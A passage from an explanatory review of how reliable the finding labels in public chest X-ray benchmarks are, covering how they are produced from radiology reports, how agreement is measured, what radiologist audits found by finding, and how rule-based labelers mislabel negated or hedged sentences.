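# Which Chest Radiograph Labels Are Least Reliable, and Why: Label Disagreement by Finding in Public Benchmarks

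## How does a chest radiograph in a benchmark get its labels, and how is agreement measured?

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a flat picture of the lungs, heart, ribs and diaphragm, made by sending a short burst of radiation through the body onto a detector. Doctors order it more than any other imaging test. Since 2017, several hospitals and universities have released very large collections of chest radiographs, with labels that mark conditions or signs such as pneumonia and pleural effusion as present or absent. Radiology papers call these conditions and signs findings. AI developers train models on the collections and then score the models by how well they match the labels, even though the labels are often wrong. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two board-certified radiologists reviewed a sample of labels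 from two of the largest collections and rejected a substantial share. That share varies greatly by finding, in large part because of how the labels were produced.

### What the picture shows

Bone absorbs much of the radiation and appears white, soft tissue appears gray, and air appears black. Healthy lungs are mostly air, so they look dark, and much of chest radiology is deciding what a pale patch in a dark lung means. In the standard frontal view, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters from the back. For patients too ill to stand, staff bring a mobile machine to the bed and take the image from the front, which makes the heart look bigger than it is. Everything between the source and the detector lands on one plane. Bone or the heart can therefore hide disease, and very small cancers usually do not show up, according to the patient guide *What Does a Chest X Ray Show?*.

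Lung opacity is the loosest term for a pale patch and means only increased density. Consolidation means, more specifically, that something has filled the air spaces of the lung. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) lists infection, edema (leaked fluid) and bleeding as possible causes. Atelectasis also makes a region of lung denser, but it does so because part of the lung has collapsed and lost volume. Pneumonia is a lung infection that commonly appears as consolidation, but the image alone does not establish it. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates pneumonia and other diagnoses, which also require symptoms, an examination and laboratory tests, from signs that a radiologist can assert from the image alone.

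Pneumothorax, one of those signs, is air in the pleural space, the thin gap between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung fall away from the wall. Pleural effusion is fluid in the same gap. In a standing patient the fluid pools at the bottom and curves up along the chest wall, but when the patient lies down, the same fluid spreads into a diffuse haze. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, usually defined as one at least half as wide as the chest. A nodule is a rounded spot up to 3 cm across, and a mass is a larger one. Either can be cancerous or harmless.

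### Five datasets

Rafferty and Rajan describe four datasets as the basis of most recent work in the field. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) built the first, *ChestX-ray8*, with images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and soon expanded it into ChestX-ray14. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built *CheXpert* at Stanford, and Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) built *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* at a Boston hospital. The fourth, PadChest, is from Spain. A fifth dataset, *VinDr-CXR*, which Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) assembled in Vietnam, is much smaller, but radiologists labeled every image in it by looking at the image.

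| Dataset | Images | Origin | Source of the labels | Did experts label the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | Reports, by program | No |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Stanford Hospital, California | Reports, by program | Yes: five radiologists read the images of 500 studies |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | Reports, by two programs | Reports only: one radiologist labeled 687 |
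| PadChest | about 160,000 | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | Reports: physicians labeled 27%, a neural network the rest | Reports only |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | Two hospitals in Hanoi | Images, by 17 radiologists | Yes: five radiologists per image, on 3,000 images |

The difference in size comes mostly from how much work the labeling takes. Once someone has written a labeler, a program that reads radiology reports and outputs labels, running it on another hundred thousand reports takes almost no extra work. Nguyen and colleagues had three radiologists read each of their 15,000 training images, which required 45,000 readings for the training set alone.

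### The CheXpert categories

Irvin and colleagues chose 14 categories based on how often reports mention them and how much they matter clinically. Twelve are pathologies: enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it), cardiomegaly, lung opacity, lung lesion (including nodules and masses), edema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, "pleural other" and fracture. The other two are "No Finding" and support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. MIMIC-CXR uses the same list. ChestX-ray14 also has 14 categories, but only seven match. For instance, it lists nodule and mass separately and has no category for lung opacity.

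Irvin and colleagues named their labels according to the Fleischner Society's glossary of thoracic imaging wherever it applied. Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues (2024) have since revised that glossary in *Fleischner Society*, partly to make usage stricter for searches of large databases. A radiologist writing a report in 2009 may not have used a term as the glossary defines it. Irvin and colleagues included pneumonia, which they acknowledge is a clinical diagnosis, because they wanted a label for images that suggested infection.

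The categories form a hierarchy. Lung opacity is the parent of consolidation and edema, consolidation is the parent of pneumonia, and enlarged cardiomediastinum is the parent of cardiomegaly. Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, state that if a child is positive, all its parents are positive too. An image with pneumonia should therefore be labeled positive for pneumonia, consolidation and lung opacity.

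The actual labels do not follow this rule. CheXpert's training set has 23,002 studies (examinations, each with one or more images) labeled positive for cardiomegaly, but only 9,020 labeled positive for its parent, enlarged cardiomediastinum, so at least 13,982 studies break the rule. This is probably because the labeler searches for words, and a radiologist who has written "cardiomegaly" sees no need to add that the cardiomediastinum is enlarged.

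The labeler gives each category one of four values: positive if the report affirms the finding, negative if it rules the finding out, uncertain if the wording is hedged (such as a pattern that "may represent" edema), and blank if the report never mentions the finding. If a report mentions a finding several times, any positive mention makes the label positive; otherwise, any uncertain mention makes it uncertain. The exception is "No Finding", which is positive when no pathology is labeled positive or uncertain, and blank otherwise.

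In MIMIC-CXR, about three studies in four have a blank label for pneumonia. Scoring a model requires a yes or a no, so researchers typically convert blanks to negatives, as *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes. How reasonable this is depends on the finding. Johnson and colleagues counted 42,335 MIMIC-CXR studies with an explicit negative for pneumothorax and 937 with one for atelectasis. Radiologists routinely write "no pneumothorax" but almost never write "no atelectasis", so a negative label for atelectasis is nearly always a converted blank.

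### From patient to score

None of these labels directly records the true state of a patient's lungs. Information is first lost in the radiograph, because a flat image hides some disease and shows other disease only faintly.

Then a radiologist writes a report. The radiologist usually knows why the patient came in and can often compare earlier images, so the report may affirm a finding that someone with only this image would not see. It may also omit something plainly visible that had no bearing on the doctor's question. Irvin and colleagues print an example report in which the radiologist describes a "diffuse reticular pattern", meaning a net-like texture, which could come from an atypical infection or from chronic scarring. The radiologist also notes that there is no focal consolidation.

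The labeler turns this text into labels. It first searches for phrases that match each category, then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and finally combines the mentions. CheXpert's labeler searches only the impression, the short summary at the end of a report, so it misses anything the radiologist wrote only in the longer findings section. In the example, it labels lung opacity positive, consolidation negative and pneumonia uncertain. Each label is a fair reading of the text, but together they contradict the hierarchy, under which a patient without consolidation cannot have pneumonia. Separately, labelers make outright errors on negated and hedged sentences.

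Each label applies to the whole study, as Rafferty and Rajan point out, so a frontal image can inherit a label for something visible only from the side. Researchers must also decide how to treat uncertain labels before they can score a model. Irvin and colleagues tried several options for training, including ignoring these labels, counting them all as positive and counting them all as negative. CheXpert's training set contains 4,576 positive pneumonia labels and 15,658 uncertain ones, so counting the uncertain ones as positive more than quadruples the number of positive pneumonia labels.

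Image-derived labels come from a reader who looks at the image, usually without the report or the patient's history, and labels what is there. Readers disagree because they use different thresholds for calling a finding present, and the usual remedy is to have several people read each image and combine their answers by a fixed rule. The CheXpert test set uses the majority vote of five radiologists. For the VinDr-CXR test set, three radiologists read each image independently, then two radiologists with more experience discussed the differences and decided, a process called adjudication. The reference standard is whichever set of labels a scorer treats as correct. It can even be the labeler's own output, and Irvin and colleagues criticized ChestX-ray14 as a benchmark for this reason.

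### Measuring agreement

As an invented example, suppose a dataset has labels for pleural effusion on 200 images, and a panel of radiologists reads the same images to provide the reference standard. The panel finds an effusion on 80 images, a prevalence of 40%.

| | Panel: effusion | Panel: no effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Label negative | 20 | 105 | 125 |
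| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of images on which the two sources give the same answer, whether positive or negative. Here it is (60 + 105) / 200, or 82.5%.

The positive predictive value (PPV) of the label is the share of positive labels that the panel confirms, here 60 / 75, or 80%. It is the relevant measure for someone who selects every image labeled "effusion" from a dataset. Because PPV uses only the top row, it would still be 80% if the label had missed 200 effusions instead of 20.

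F1, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, also accounts for those misses. Sensitivity is the share of true effusions that the label identifies, here 60 / 80, or 75%. From the table, F1 = 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 15 + 20) = 0.77. The calculation does not use the 105 shared negatives.

Papers that introduce a dataset often report an F1 score for how well its automatic labels match human annotations of the same reports. Wang and colleagues give 94.4% for the ChestX-ray14 labels, measured against 900 reports that two people had annotated by hand. Bustos and colleagues give 0.93 for PadChest's automatic labels, and Irvin and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues also tested their labelers on reports that radiologists had labeled. These tests check labels against the report and not the image, so a labeler could score perfectly and still give an image the wrong label if the report described the image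 poorly.

Kappa corrects for luck. Two sources that assigned labels at random would still agree on many images, and kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the label is positive for 37.5% of images and the panel for 40%. If the two were independent, both would be positive on 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.15 of the images and both negative on 0.625 × 0.60 = 0.375, for a chance agreement of 0.525. Kappa is then (0.825 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525), or 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The same 200 images therefore give four correct values, 82.5%, 80%, 0.77 and 0.63, which spread much further apart when the finding is rare.

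Uncertain labels complicate these measurements because a two-by-two table only allows positive and negative. Fytas and colleagues keep all three values and use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between positive and negative as worse than one between positive and uncertain. Jain and colleagues instead calculate kappa twice, once counting every uncertain label as agreeing with the reference standard and once counting every one as disagreeing. When they compared a radiologist's labels for the CheXpert test reports with the panel's labels for the images, kappa for atelectasis ranged from −0.01 to 0.46. For a finding so often labeled uncertain, any single kappa depends heavily on how the uncertain labels are counted.

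The last measure, AUROC, applies to models that output a score for each image instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a random labeled-positive image gets a higher score than a random labeled-negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model scores three labeled-positive images at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two labeled-negative images at 0.7 and 0.3. The positive image has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.67. If the label on the 0.4 image was wrong and the finding is absent, correcting it raises AUROC to 0.83 without any change to the model, because the positive image then has the higher score in five of the six pairs.

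## Which labels do radiologists reject most often?

Radiologists most often rejected labels for lung cancer, pneumonia and pneumothorax in the two datasets that Rafferty and Rajan audited at the University of Edinburgh in 2025. The radiologists accepted about a third of those labels, compared with nearly three quarters of the labels for cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and "No Finding". Earlier reviews of ChestX-ray14 also found poor pneumonia labels, but one found that the pneumothorax labels were among the most reliable.

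### The Edinburgh audit

Rafferty and Rajan picked MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert because both include the written reports and take their labels from the same program. They drew 120 images from each, 20 for each of six labels. The two radiologists recorded whether they agreed with each image's label and, if not, named the finding they would have chosen. Rafferty and Rajan replaced CheXpert's broader "lung lesion" category with "lung cancer" on the advice of a consultant radiologist.

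| Label | MIMIC-CXR, Expert 1 | MIMIC-CXR, Expert 2 | CheXpert, Expert 1 | CheXpert, Expert 2 | Accepted, all four columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% | 65 of 80 |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% | 58 of 80 |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% | 52 of 80 |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% | 27 of 80 |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 26 of 80 |
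| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 23 of 80 |
| All labels | 51.7% | 59.1% | 49.3% | 50.0% | 251 of 480 |

The bottom row averages the acceptance rates as if every label were equally common. In the MIMIC-CXR images that Rafferty and Rajan prepared for training models, "No Finding" makes up 45% of the labels and lung cancer 4%. Weighting the acceptance rates by each label's share raises the MIMIC-CXR average from 55% to about 71%. The same calculation raises the CheXpert average from 50% to 56%. Someone who uses the whole dataset therefore gets a smaller share of bad labels than the audit's totals suggest. The weighting makes no difference to someone who uses only the cases with one label, such as pneumonia.

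When the radiologists rejected a lung cancer, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion or pneumonia label, they often replaced it with "No Finding." The two experts rejected lung cancer labels 57 times between them, and Rafferty and Rajan count 18 cases relabeled as "No Finding" and 13 as infection or effusion. The radiologists also changed pneumonia labels to effusion or atelectasis, and effusion labels to infection, consolidation or, occasionally, lung cancer. Some of these replacements may not contradict the original label, since a patient can have pneumonia and an effusion at once.

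Rafferty and Rajan then pulled the original report for every image on which at least one expert had rejected the label. In MIMIC-CXR, they judged that the report supported the expert's answer in 61 cases, the dataset's label in 8 and neither in 5. In CheXpert, the counts were 64, 5 and 1. For example, one woman with a cough was labeled as having pneumonia, although her radiologist had written "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Both experts chose "No Finding". Where the report supports the expert, the program probably introduced the error when it extracted the label. The few cases in which the report supported the dataset's label mostly involved pneumothorax or pneumonia labels that an expert had replaced with pleural effusion.

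This is the audit's most useful result because it shows where the errors arise as well as how many there are. Its weakness is that whoever compared the reports had to decide which side each one supported, and many reports are vague enough to leave room for judgment.

### How much can 20 images show?

Each percentage in the table is based on 20 images, so changing one verdict moves it by five points. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a sample. The four intervals below come from Expert 1's reading of MIMIC-CXR and use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples.

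| Label | Accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| Pneumonia | 9 of 20 | 26% to 66% |
| Pneumothorax | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |
| Lung cancer | 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% |

The audit gives no basis for ranking the three worst labels against each other, because their intervals overlap heavily. The widest gap between any two of them in any column is the one here between pneumonia and lung cancer, 9 against 3. If those two labels were equally reliable, a gap at least this wide would still have an 8% chance of arising, by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. With twelve such gaps in the table, one of this size is unremarkable. The order also changes from column to column. Both experts trusted lung cancer least on MIMIC-CXR, but on CheXpert, Expert 1 trusted pneumothorax least and Expert 2 trusted pneumonia least. Over all four columns, the totals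 for the three labels differ by at most four verdicts out of 80.

Both experts accepted the upper three labels much more often than the lower three. Expert 1 accepted 85 of 120 labels in the upper group and 35 of 120 in the lower, and Expert 2 accepted 90 and 41. Chance in the selection of images cannot plausibly explain differences that large.

### What the audit could not measure

Rafferty and Rajan selected images by their labels, so the acceptance rates estimate each label's PPV, which does not account for findings the labels missed. The "No Finding" row is a partial exception, because that label means every listed pathology is absent. The experts rejected it 15% to 25% of the time, usually because they saw an enlarged heart or an effusion that the labels had missed. This row covers only images with no pathology label, so the audit does not measure how often, for example, an image labeled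 for effusion also shows an unlabeled pneumonia.

The experts also knew the label when they judged each image. People who see a proposed answer first tend to favor it, an effect called anchoring, especially when the image is ambiguous and agreeing is easy. Anchoring would make the acceptance rates too high, so radiologists who read the same images without seeing the labels would probably have confirmed even fewer of them. The size of the effect is unknown, but Rafferty and Rajan could have estimated it by including some deliberately false labels and counting how many the experts accepted.

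Rafferty and Rajan report that the two experts disagreed on 24 MIMIC-CXR images and 23 CheXpert images, with one accepting the label and the other rejecting it. In 40 of those 47 cases, the expert who rejected the label saw nothing wrong or could not make out the finding. For example, one patient's report described a small effusion that only one expert saw. Rafferty and Rajan attribute these disagreements to image quality, but two radiologists with different thresholds for calling a faint finding present would produce the same pattern on good images.

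### Counts that do not fit together

The counts for the three MIMIC-CXR categories in the report comparison (61, 8 and 5) add up to 74, but Rafferty and Rajan report 71 cases. Perhaps they counted three images twice because the experts had proposed different replacements.

More seriously, the count of 24 splits, or labels that only one expert rejected, is inconsistent with the experts' totals. Expert 1 rejected 58 MIMIC-CXR labels and Expert 2 rejected 49, or 107 in total. Each label that both rejected adds two to that total, so the number of splits must be odd, not 24. If 71 images had at least one rejection, both experts rejected 36 labels and only one rejected the other 35. For CheXpert, the same arithmetic gives 19 splits, but Rafferty and Rajan report 23. The revised manuscript, prepared for *Philosophical Transactions A*, repeats all of these counts.

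The acceptance rates by label still hold despite this discrepancy, because the MIMIC-CXR columns reproduce the 58 and 49 rejections exactly, although Expert 1's CheXpert column averages 48.3% rather than the printed 49.3%. The main result of the report comparison also holds, because 61 is a large majority of either 71 or 74. The experts' agreement with each other is less certain, since their kappa on MIMIC-CXR would be about 0.60 with 24 disagreements and about 0.41 with 35.

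A more serious gap is that Rafferty and Rajan do not state whether their sample counted uncertain labels as positive, though they recommend that dataset developers document how they handle uncertainty. Uncertain pneumonia labels far outnumber positive ones in CheXpert, so if a sample treated both as positive, about 15 out of 20 pneumonia images would be ones originally labeled uncertain.

If the audit counted uncertain labels as positive, some of the rejections would not be the labeler's mistakes. An expert who sees no pneumonia can easily read a hedged report as supporting that view, and the labeler would have been right to mark the case uncertain. The error would come from later converting "uncertain" to "positive". The low acceptance rates would still be a fair warning to anyone who makes the same conversion, but they would understate the reliability of the labels that CheXpert itself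 marks positive.

### Earlier reviews of ChestX-ray14

Doubts about these labels predate the Edinburgh audit. When Wang and colleagues released ChestX-ray14 in 2017, they wrote that they expected its labels to be more than 90% accurate. A radiologist in Adelaide then reviewed images from the dataset. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) reprints that review, which first appeared in a journal in 2020.

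Oakden-Rayner took 50 random images for each label and judged only whether that label was right. Because Wang and colleagues had not defined their labels, Oakden-Rayner applied two rules. The permissive rule accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, however faintly. The clinical rule was closer to what a radiologist would report in normal practice. The last column below gives the PPV that Wang and colleagues measured by comparing their program's output with the text of reports from another collection, Open-i.

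| Label | PPV on the image, permissive | PPV on the image, clinical | PPV against report text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 94% | 78% | – |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural thickening | 84% | 52% | – |
| Consolidation | 80% | 66% | – |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Edema | 76% | 40% | – |
| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
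| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Mass | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% | – |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |

The stricter rule lowered PPV by 36 points for edema and 30 for atelectasis, but by only 4 for effusion and not at all for pneumothorax. A single PPV for edema therefore depends as much on the reader's standards as on the label. The emphysema label was unreliable under either rule because the word covers both a lung disease and air trapped under the skin, and in 86% of the cases the patient had the second.

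This review's pneumothorax results conflict with the Edinburgh audit's. Most of the confirmed cases had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Among images without a drain, the PPV fell to 60%. That figure must be based on about 15 images, too few to rule out a true rate as low as the ones in Edinburgh.

Oakden-Rayner's review has the same main limits as the later one. A single reader judged the images, knew every label in advance and checked only positive labels. Checking only positive labels misses unlabeled cases. Hernia labels, for example, were almost always correct, but Oakden-Rayner came across many hernias that had no label. The released images also had fewer gray levels than the originals, so the heart often appeared solid white and hid anything behind it.

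Oakden-Rayner and the Edinburgh team disagree about where the errors come from. Oakden-Rayner found that the labels matched the report text well but the images much less well, and concluded that the main problem was the reports, because radiologists leave findings out of them. But omissions cause false negatives, which PPV does not count. A false positive occurs when the radiologist reported something that a later reader could not see, or when the program misread the report. Nobody outside the NIH can check which happened, because the NIH did not release the reports. Rafferty and Rajan could read the reports for their own images, so their evidence on this point is more direct, although the doubt about uncertain labels still applies.

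Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared the original ChestX-ray14 labels with those of two other groups that had relabeled parts of the dataset by looking at the images. For a pneumonia detection contest on Kaggle, a single radiologist had marked each image for lung opacity. A team at Google had used three readers per image and covered four findings. Against these new labels, the original ones had an F1 of 0.48 for nodule or mass, 0.45 for pneumothorax and only 0.10 for pneumonia. The two relabelings also overlapped on lung opacity, where they matched each other with an F1 of 0.73.

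Much of the low F1 of 0.10 comes from comparing a narrow label with a broad one. Cohen and colleagues counted every lung opacity in the Kaggle labels as pneumonia, which made 9,555 images positive. Suppose that 1,000 of the images had an original pneumonia label, and that the radiologist had found an opacity in every one. The labels would have a PPV of 100%, but they would miss the other 8,555 opacities, so F1 would be only 0.19. With a PPV of 60%, which is Oakden-Rayner's permissive figure, F1 would be 0.11, so his result is compatible with the 0.10. Pneumonia F1 scores tend to be low even for radiologists. Oakden-Rayner cites another team's test, in which radiologists scored between 0.35 and 0.44 against that team's image-derived labels, and the original labels scored 0.288.

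Cohen and colleagues suspected disagreement between radiologists more than faulty labeling software, partly because two labelers gave nearly identical output on MIMIC-CXR. This agreement is weak evidence, since two programs with similar rules can make the same mistakes. Their experiments training models on one dataset and testing them on another are more informative. The models did best on cardiomegaly, edema and effusion. Models trained on other datasets did badly against the ChestX-ray14 pneumonia labels but predicted pneumonia well on the remaining datasets, which suggests that the ChestX-ray14 pneumonia label is unusual.

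Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, used kappa to compare the ChestX-ray14 labels with four sets of expert image labels. Agreement with three of the sets was moderate at best, and for pneumonia, consolidation, edema, emphysema, fibrosis and pleural thickening it ranged from none to slight (a kappa of 0.20 or less on the usual scale). The fourth set, which Wang and colleagues had released with the dataset, agreed almost perfectly with the labels for some findings. This is weak support for the labels because the radiologist had been told which disease to look for in each image.

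### Where the audits agree

Pneumonia is the only finding that scores poorly in every comparison. "No Finding" and pleural effusion score higher than pneumonia in both audits that measured PPV. Oakden-Rayner's figures have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so small differences in that column mean little. The F1 scores are on a different scale from the percentages, so they can be compared only with each other.

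| Finding | Rafferty and Rajan: labels accepted | Oakden-Rayner: PPV, permissive / clinical | Cohen and colleagues: F1 | Do the audits agree on its place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 75–85% | 76% / 62% | – | Yes, above pneumonia |
| Pleural effusion | 55–70% | 74% / 70% | – | Yes, above pneumonia |
| Cardiomegaly | 50–95% | 70% / 52% | – | Mostly, but level with pneumonia under the clinical rule |
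| Lung cancer (nodule or mass) | 15–40% | Nodule 76% / 64%, mass 64% / 46% | 0.48 | Partly: mass is low, nodule is not |
| Pneumonia | 15–45% | 60% / 50% | 0.10 | Yes, at or near the bottom |
| Pneumothorax | 20–40% | 90% / 90%, or 60% without a drain | 0.45 | No |

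## How does the wording of a report produce a wrong label?

The Edinburgh audit suggests that most wrong labels arise when a program turns the report into labels. The programs that labeled the older public datasets follow fixed rules, so one can often trace a wrong label to the phrase that caused it.

### The steps of a rule-based labeler

The NIH team used NegBio, the forerunner of the CheXpert labeler, for ChestX-ray14. NegBio mainly handles negation, because radiologists name many findings only to rule them out. When Peng, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *NegBio*, counted every finding mentioned in the Open-i reports as present, only 13.8% of the positives were correct.

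Early versions of the older program NegEx looked for a word such as "no" or "clear" and negated any finding within a fixed number of words. They failed to negate the effusion in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" because it comes too many words after "clear". NegBio uses the grammatical links between words, so "clear" can negate a finding at any distance. With NegBio, the share of positive labels that were correct rose to 89.8% on Open-i and 94.4% on NIH reports.

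The CheXpert labeler analyzes grammar in the same way. It first searches the impression for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the entries. The pneumonia list includes "infection", and the edema list includes "heart failure" and "vascular congestion". The only entry for fracture is "fracture".

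Next, the labeler tests each mention against some uncertainty rules, then the negation rules, then more uncertainty rules. One negation rule matches "exclude", so Irvin and colleagues placed an uncertainty rule for "cannot exclude" ahead of it, which lets the labeler mark "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain rather than negative. A mention that matches no rule is labeled positive, even if the report denies the finding in words the rules don't cover.

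Because any positive mention makes the final label positive, one misclassified mention can outweigh several correct ones.

### One report, sentence by sentence

In this invented example, a doctor orders a radiograph for a patient with a fever, and the radiologist writes a five-sentence impression. The table shows how a rule-based labeler could mislabel each sentence.

| Impression | Correct label | What can go wrong | Wrong label |
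|---|---|---|---|
| No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia. | Pneumonia negative | "No" negates consolidation but not pneumonia | Pneumonia positive |
| Cannot exclude small effusion. | Pleural effusion uncertain | A negation rule matches "exclude" | Pleural effusion negative |
| Heart is mildly enlarged. | Cardiomegaly positive | The phrase is not on the list | Cardiomegaly blank |
| No pneumothorax. Dark area at the right apex reflects emphysema rather than a pneumothorax. | Pneumothorax negative | The second mention matches no negation rule and overrides the first | Pneumothorax positive |

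The patient has an enlarged heart and perhaps a little fluid, but the dataset would record pneumonia and a pneumothorax instead.

Real reports have produced most of these errors. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report on a patient with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Its impression is the first sentence in the table, and the image is labeled positive for pneumonia. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, found that the CheXpert labeler searches for "the heart" and "heart size" but not for "heart" alone, so it left cardiomegaly blank when a radiologist called the heart mildly enlarged. The labeler also marked another of their example reports, worded much like the table's last row, positive for pneumothorax.

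The CheXpert labeler marks "cannot exclude" as uncertain, which is how Irvin and colleagues define the phrase. NegBio has no rule for it, although Peng and colleagues treat it as a double negative that affirms the finding. The two teams would therefore disagree about the correct label even if both programs worked perfectly.

### Which findings does each kind of error affect?

Missed negation most affects the labels for findings that radiologists often deny. Johnson and colleagues compared the CheXpert labeler's output with a radiologist's labels for 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. The labeler detected 96% of the denials of pleural effusion but only 71% of the denials of pneumonia. Combining these rates with the number of negative labels in the full dataset gives a rough estimate of how many denials the labeler missed.

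| Finding | Denials recognized | Estimated denials missed | Positive labels | Missed denials per 100 positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 71% | 8,500 | 15,769 | 54 |
| Pneumothorax | 91% | 3,800 | 9,317 | 41 |
| Edema | 82% | 3,900 | 26,455 | 15 |
| Cardiomegaly | 72% | 5,300 | 39,094 | 13 |
| Consolidation | 96% | 300 | 10,487 | 3 |
| Pleural effusion | 96% | 1,000 | 53,188 | 2 |

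The last column probably overstates the false positives, because some missed denials become uncertain or blank instead of positive. Johnson and colleagues also chose the 687 reports to include many examples of each finding, so the rates may differ in the full dataset. Still, the results are far worse for pneumonia and pneumothorax than for effusion, as they were in the Edinburgh audit. The labeler recognizes most denials of pneumothorax, but there are more than four denials for every positive label, so even a low error rate could add many false positives.

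Some reports rule out a finding without using a negative word. Smit and colleagues found that the CheXpert labeler marked pneumonia as positive in a report that said "pneumonia is completely resolved", and cardiomegaly as positive in one that described the heart as "slightly larger but still within normal range". Punctuation and spacing also cause errors. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* describes NegEx and NegBio failing on numbered lists that omit the space after the number, and on checklist entries such as "Metastasis (−)".

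Hedging mostly affects pneumonia, consolidation and atelectasis, which can look alike. The CheXpert labeler marked consolidation positive when a report stated that it "cannot be entirely excluded", because the labeler's rule for "cannot exclude" didn't allow for the word "entirely". It also marked atelectasis positive when the radiologist thought it might be hard to tell from pneumonia. The labeler's F1 for recognizing uncertain mentions was 0.82 for pneumonia and 0.92 for consolidation on Stanford reports, but 0.47 and 0.21 on the Boston reports in MIMIC-CXR. The Boston figure for consolidation is based on only 17 uncertain cases, but the drop suggests that rules written for one hospital's phrasing work less well on another's.

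Synonyms matter most for findings without a standard name. Radiologists nearly always use the word "pneumothorax", and the labeler found 99.5% of its mentions in the Boston reports. It found only 60% of the mentions of an enlarged cardiomediastinum, which a radiologist may describe as "mediastinum widened". NegBio also missed 30% of nodules on Open-i. A list of synonyms can also be too broad. Because "heart failure" counts as edema, an impression that mentions a patient's old heart failure could produce an edema label for clear lungs.

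The indication, the doctor's stated reason for the examination, can also enter the text that the labeler searches. Johnson and colleagues used the impression for 83% of the MIMIC-CXR reports and the findings section for 12%. For the remaining 5%, which had neither heading, they used the last section, whatever it contained. Radiologists also repeat the doctor's question when they answer it in the impression. This mainly affects pneumonia labels because doctors ask about pneumonia so often. The lymphoma patient's image also has a lung cancer label, although the impression mentions no cancer. The word "lymphoma" appears only in the indication and the findings section, so text from outside the impression may have produced that label.

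In MIMIC-CXR, a report covers about 1.7 images on average, so a label that matches the report can still be wrong for one of its images.

### Scores by finding

Smit and colleagues built CheXbert to replace the hand-written rules. They started with BERT, a language model that turns text into numerical representations, and trained it to imitate the CheXpert labeler on about 190,000 reports. They then trained it on 1,000 reports labeled by radiologists, plus copies of those reports reworded by translating them into German and back. The table compares both labelers with a radiologist's reading of the same 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. Each score is the average F1 for positive, negative and uncertain labels, weighted by how common each label is.

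| Finding | CheXpert labeler | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Edema | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Consolidation | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Lung opacity | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Lung lesion | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Fracture | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.61 | 0.71 |
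| No Finding | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Pleural other | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Pneumonia improved the most, which suggests much of its error came from the rules. Lung lesion and lung opacity did not improve.

"No Finding" scored low here, although radiologists in the Edinburgh audit accepted it more often than any other label. The difference is largely due to prevalence. Only 30 of the 687 reports truly had no finding, and the CheXpert labeler marked about 68 that way, so most of its "No Finding" labels were wrong. In the full dataset, about a third of studies have the label, and far more of them are truly normal.

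### Counting uncertain labels

Counting uncertain labels as positive raises the number of positives far more for some findings than for others. Counting them as negative gives the same number of positives as dropping the studies with uncertain labels, but dropping studies shrinks the dataset. The table shows the results of all three policies for the 187,641 studies in CheXpert's training set.

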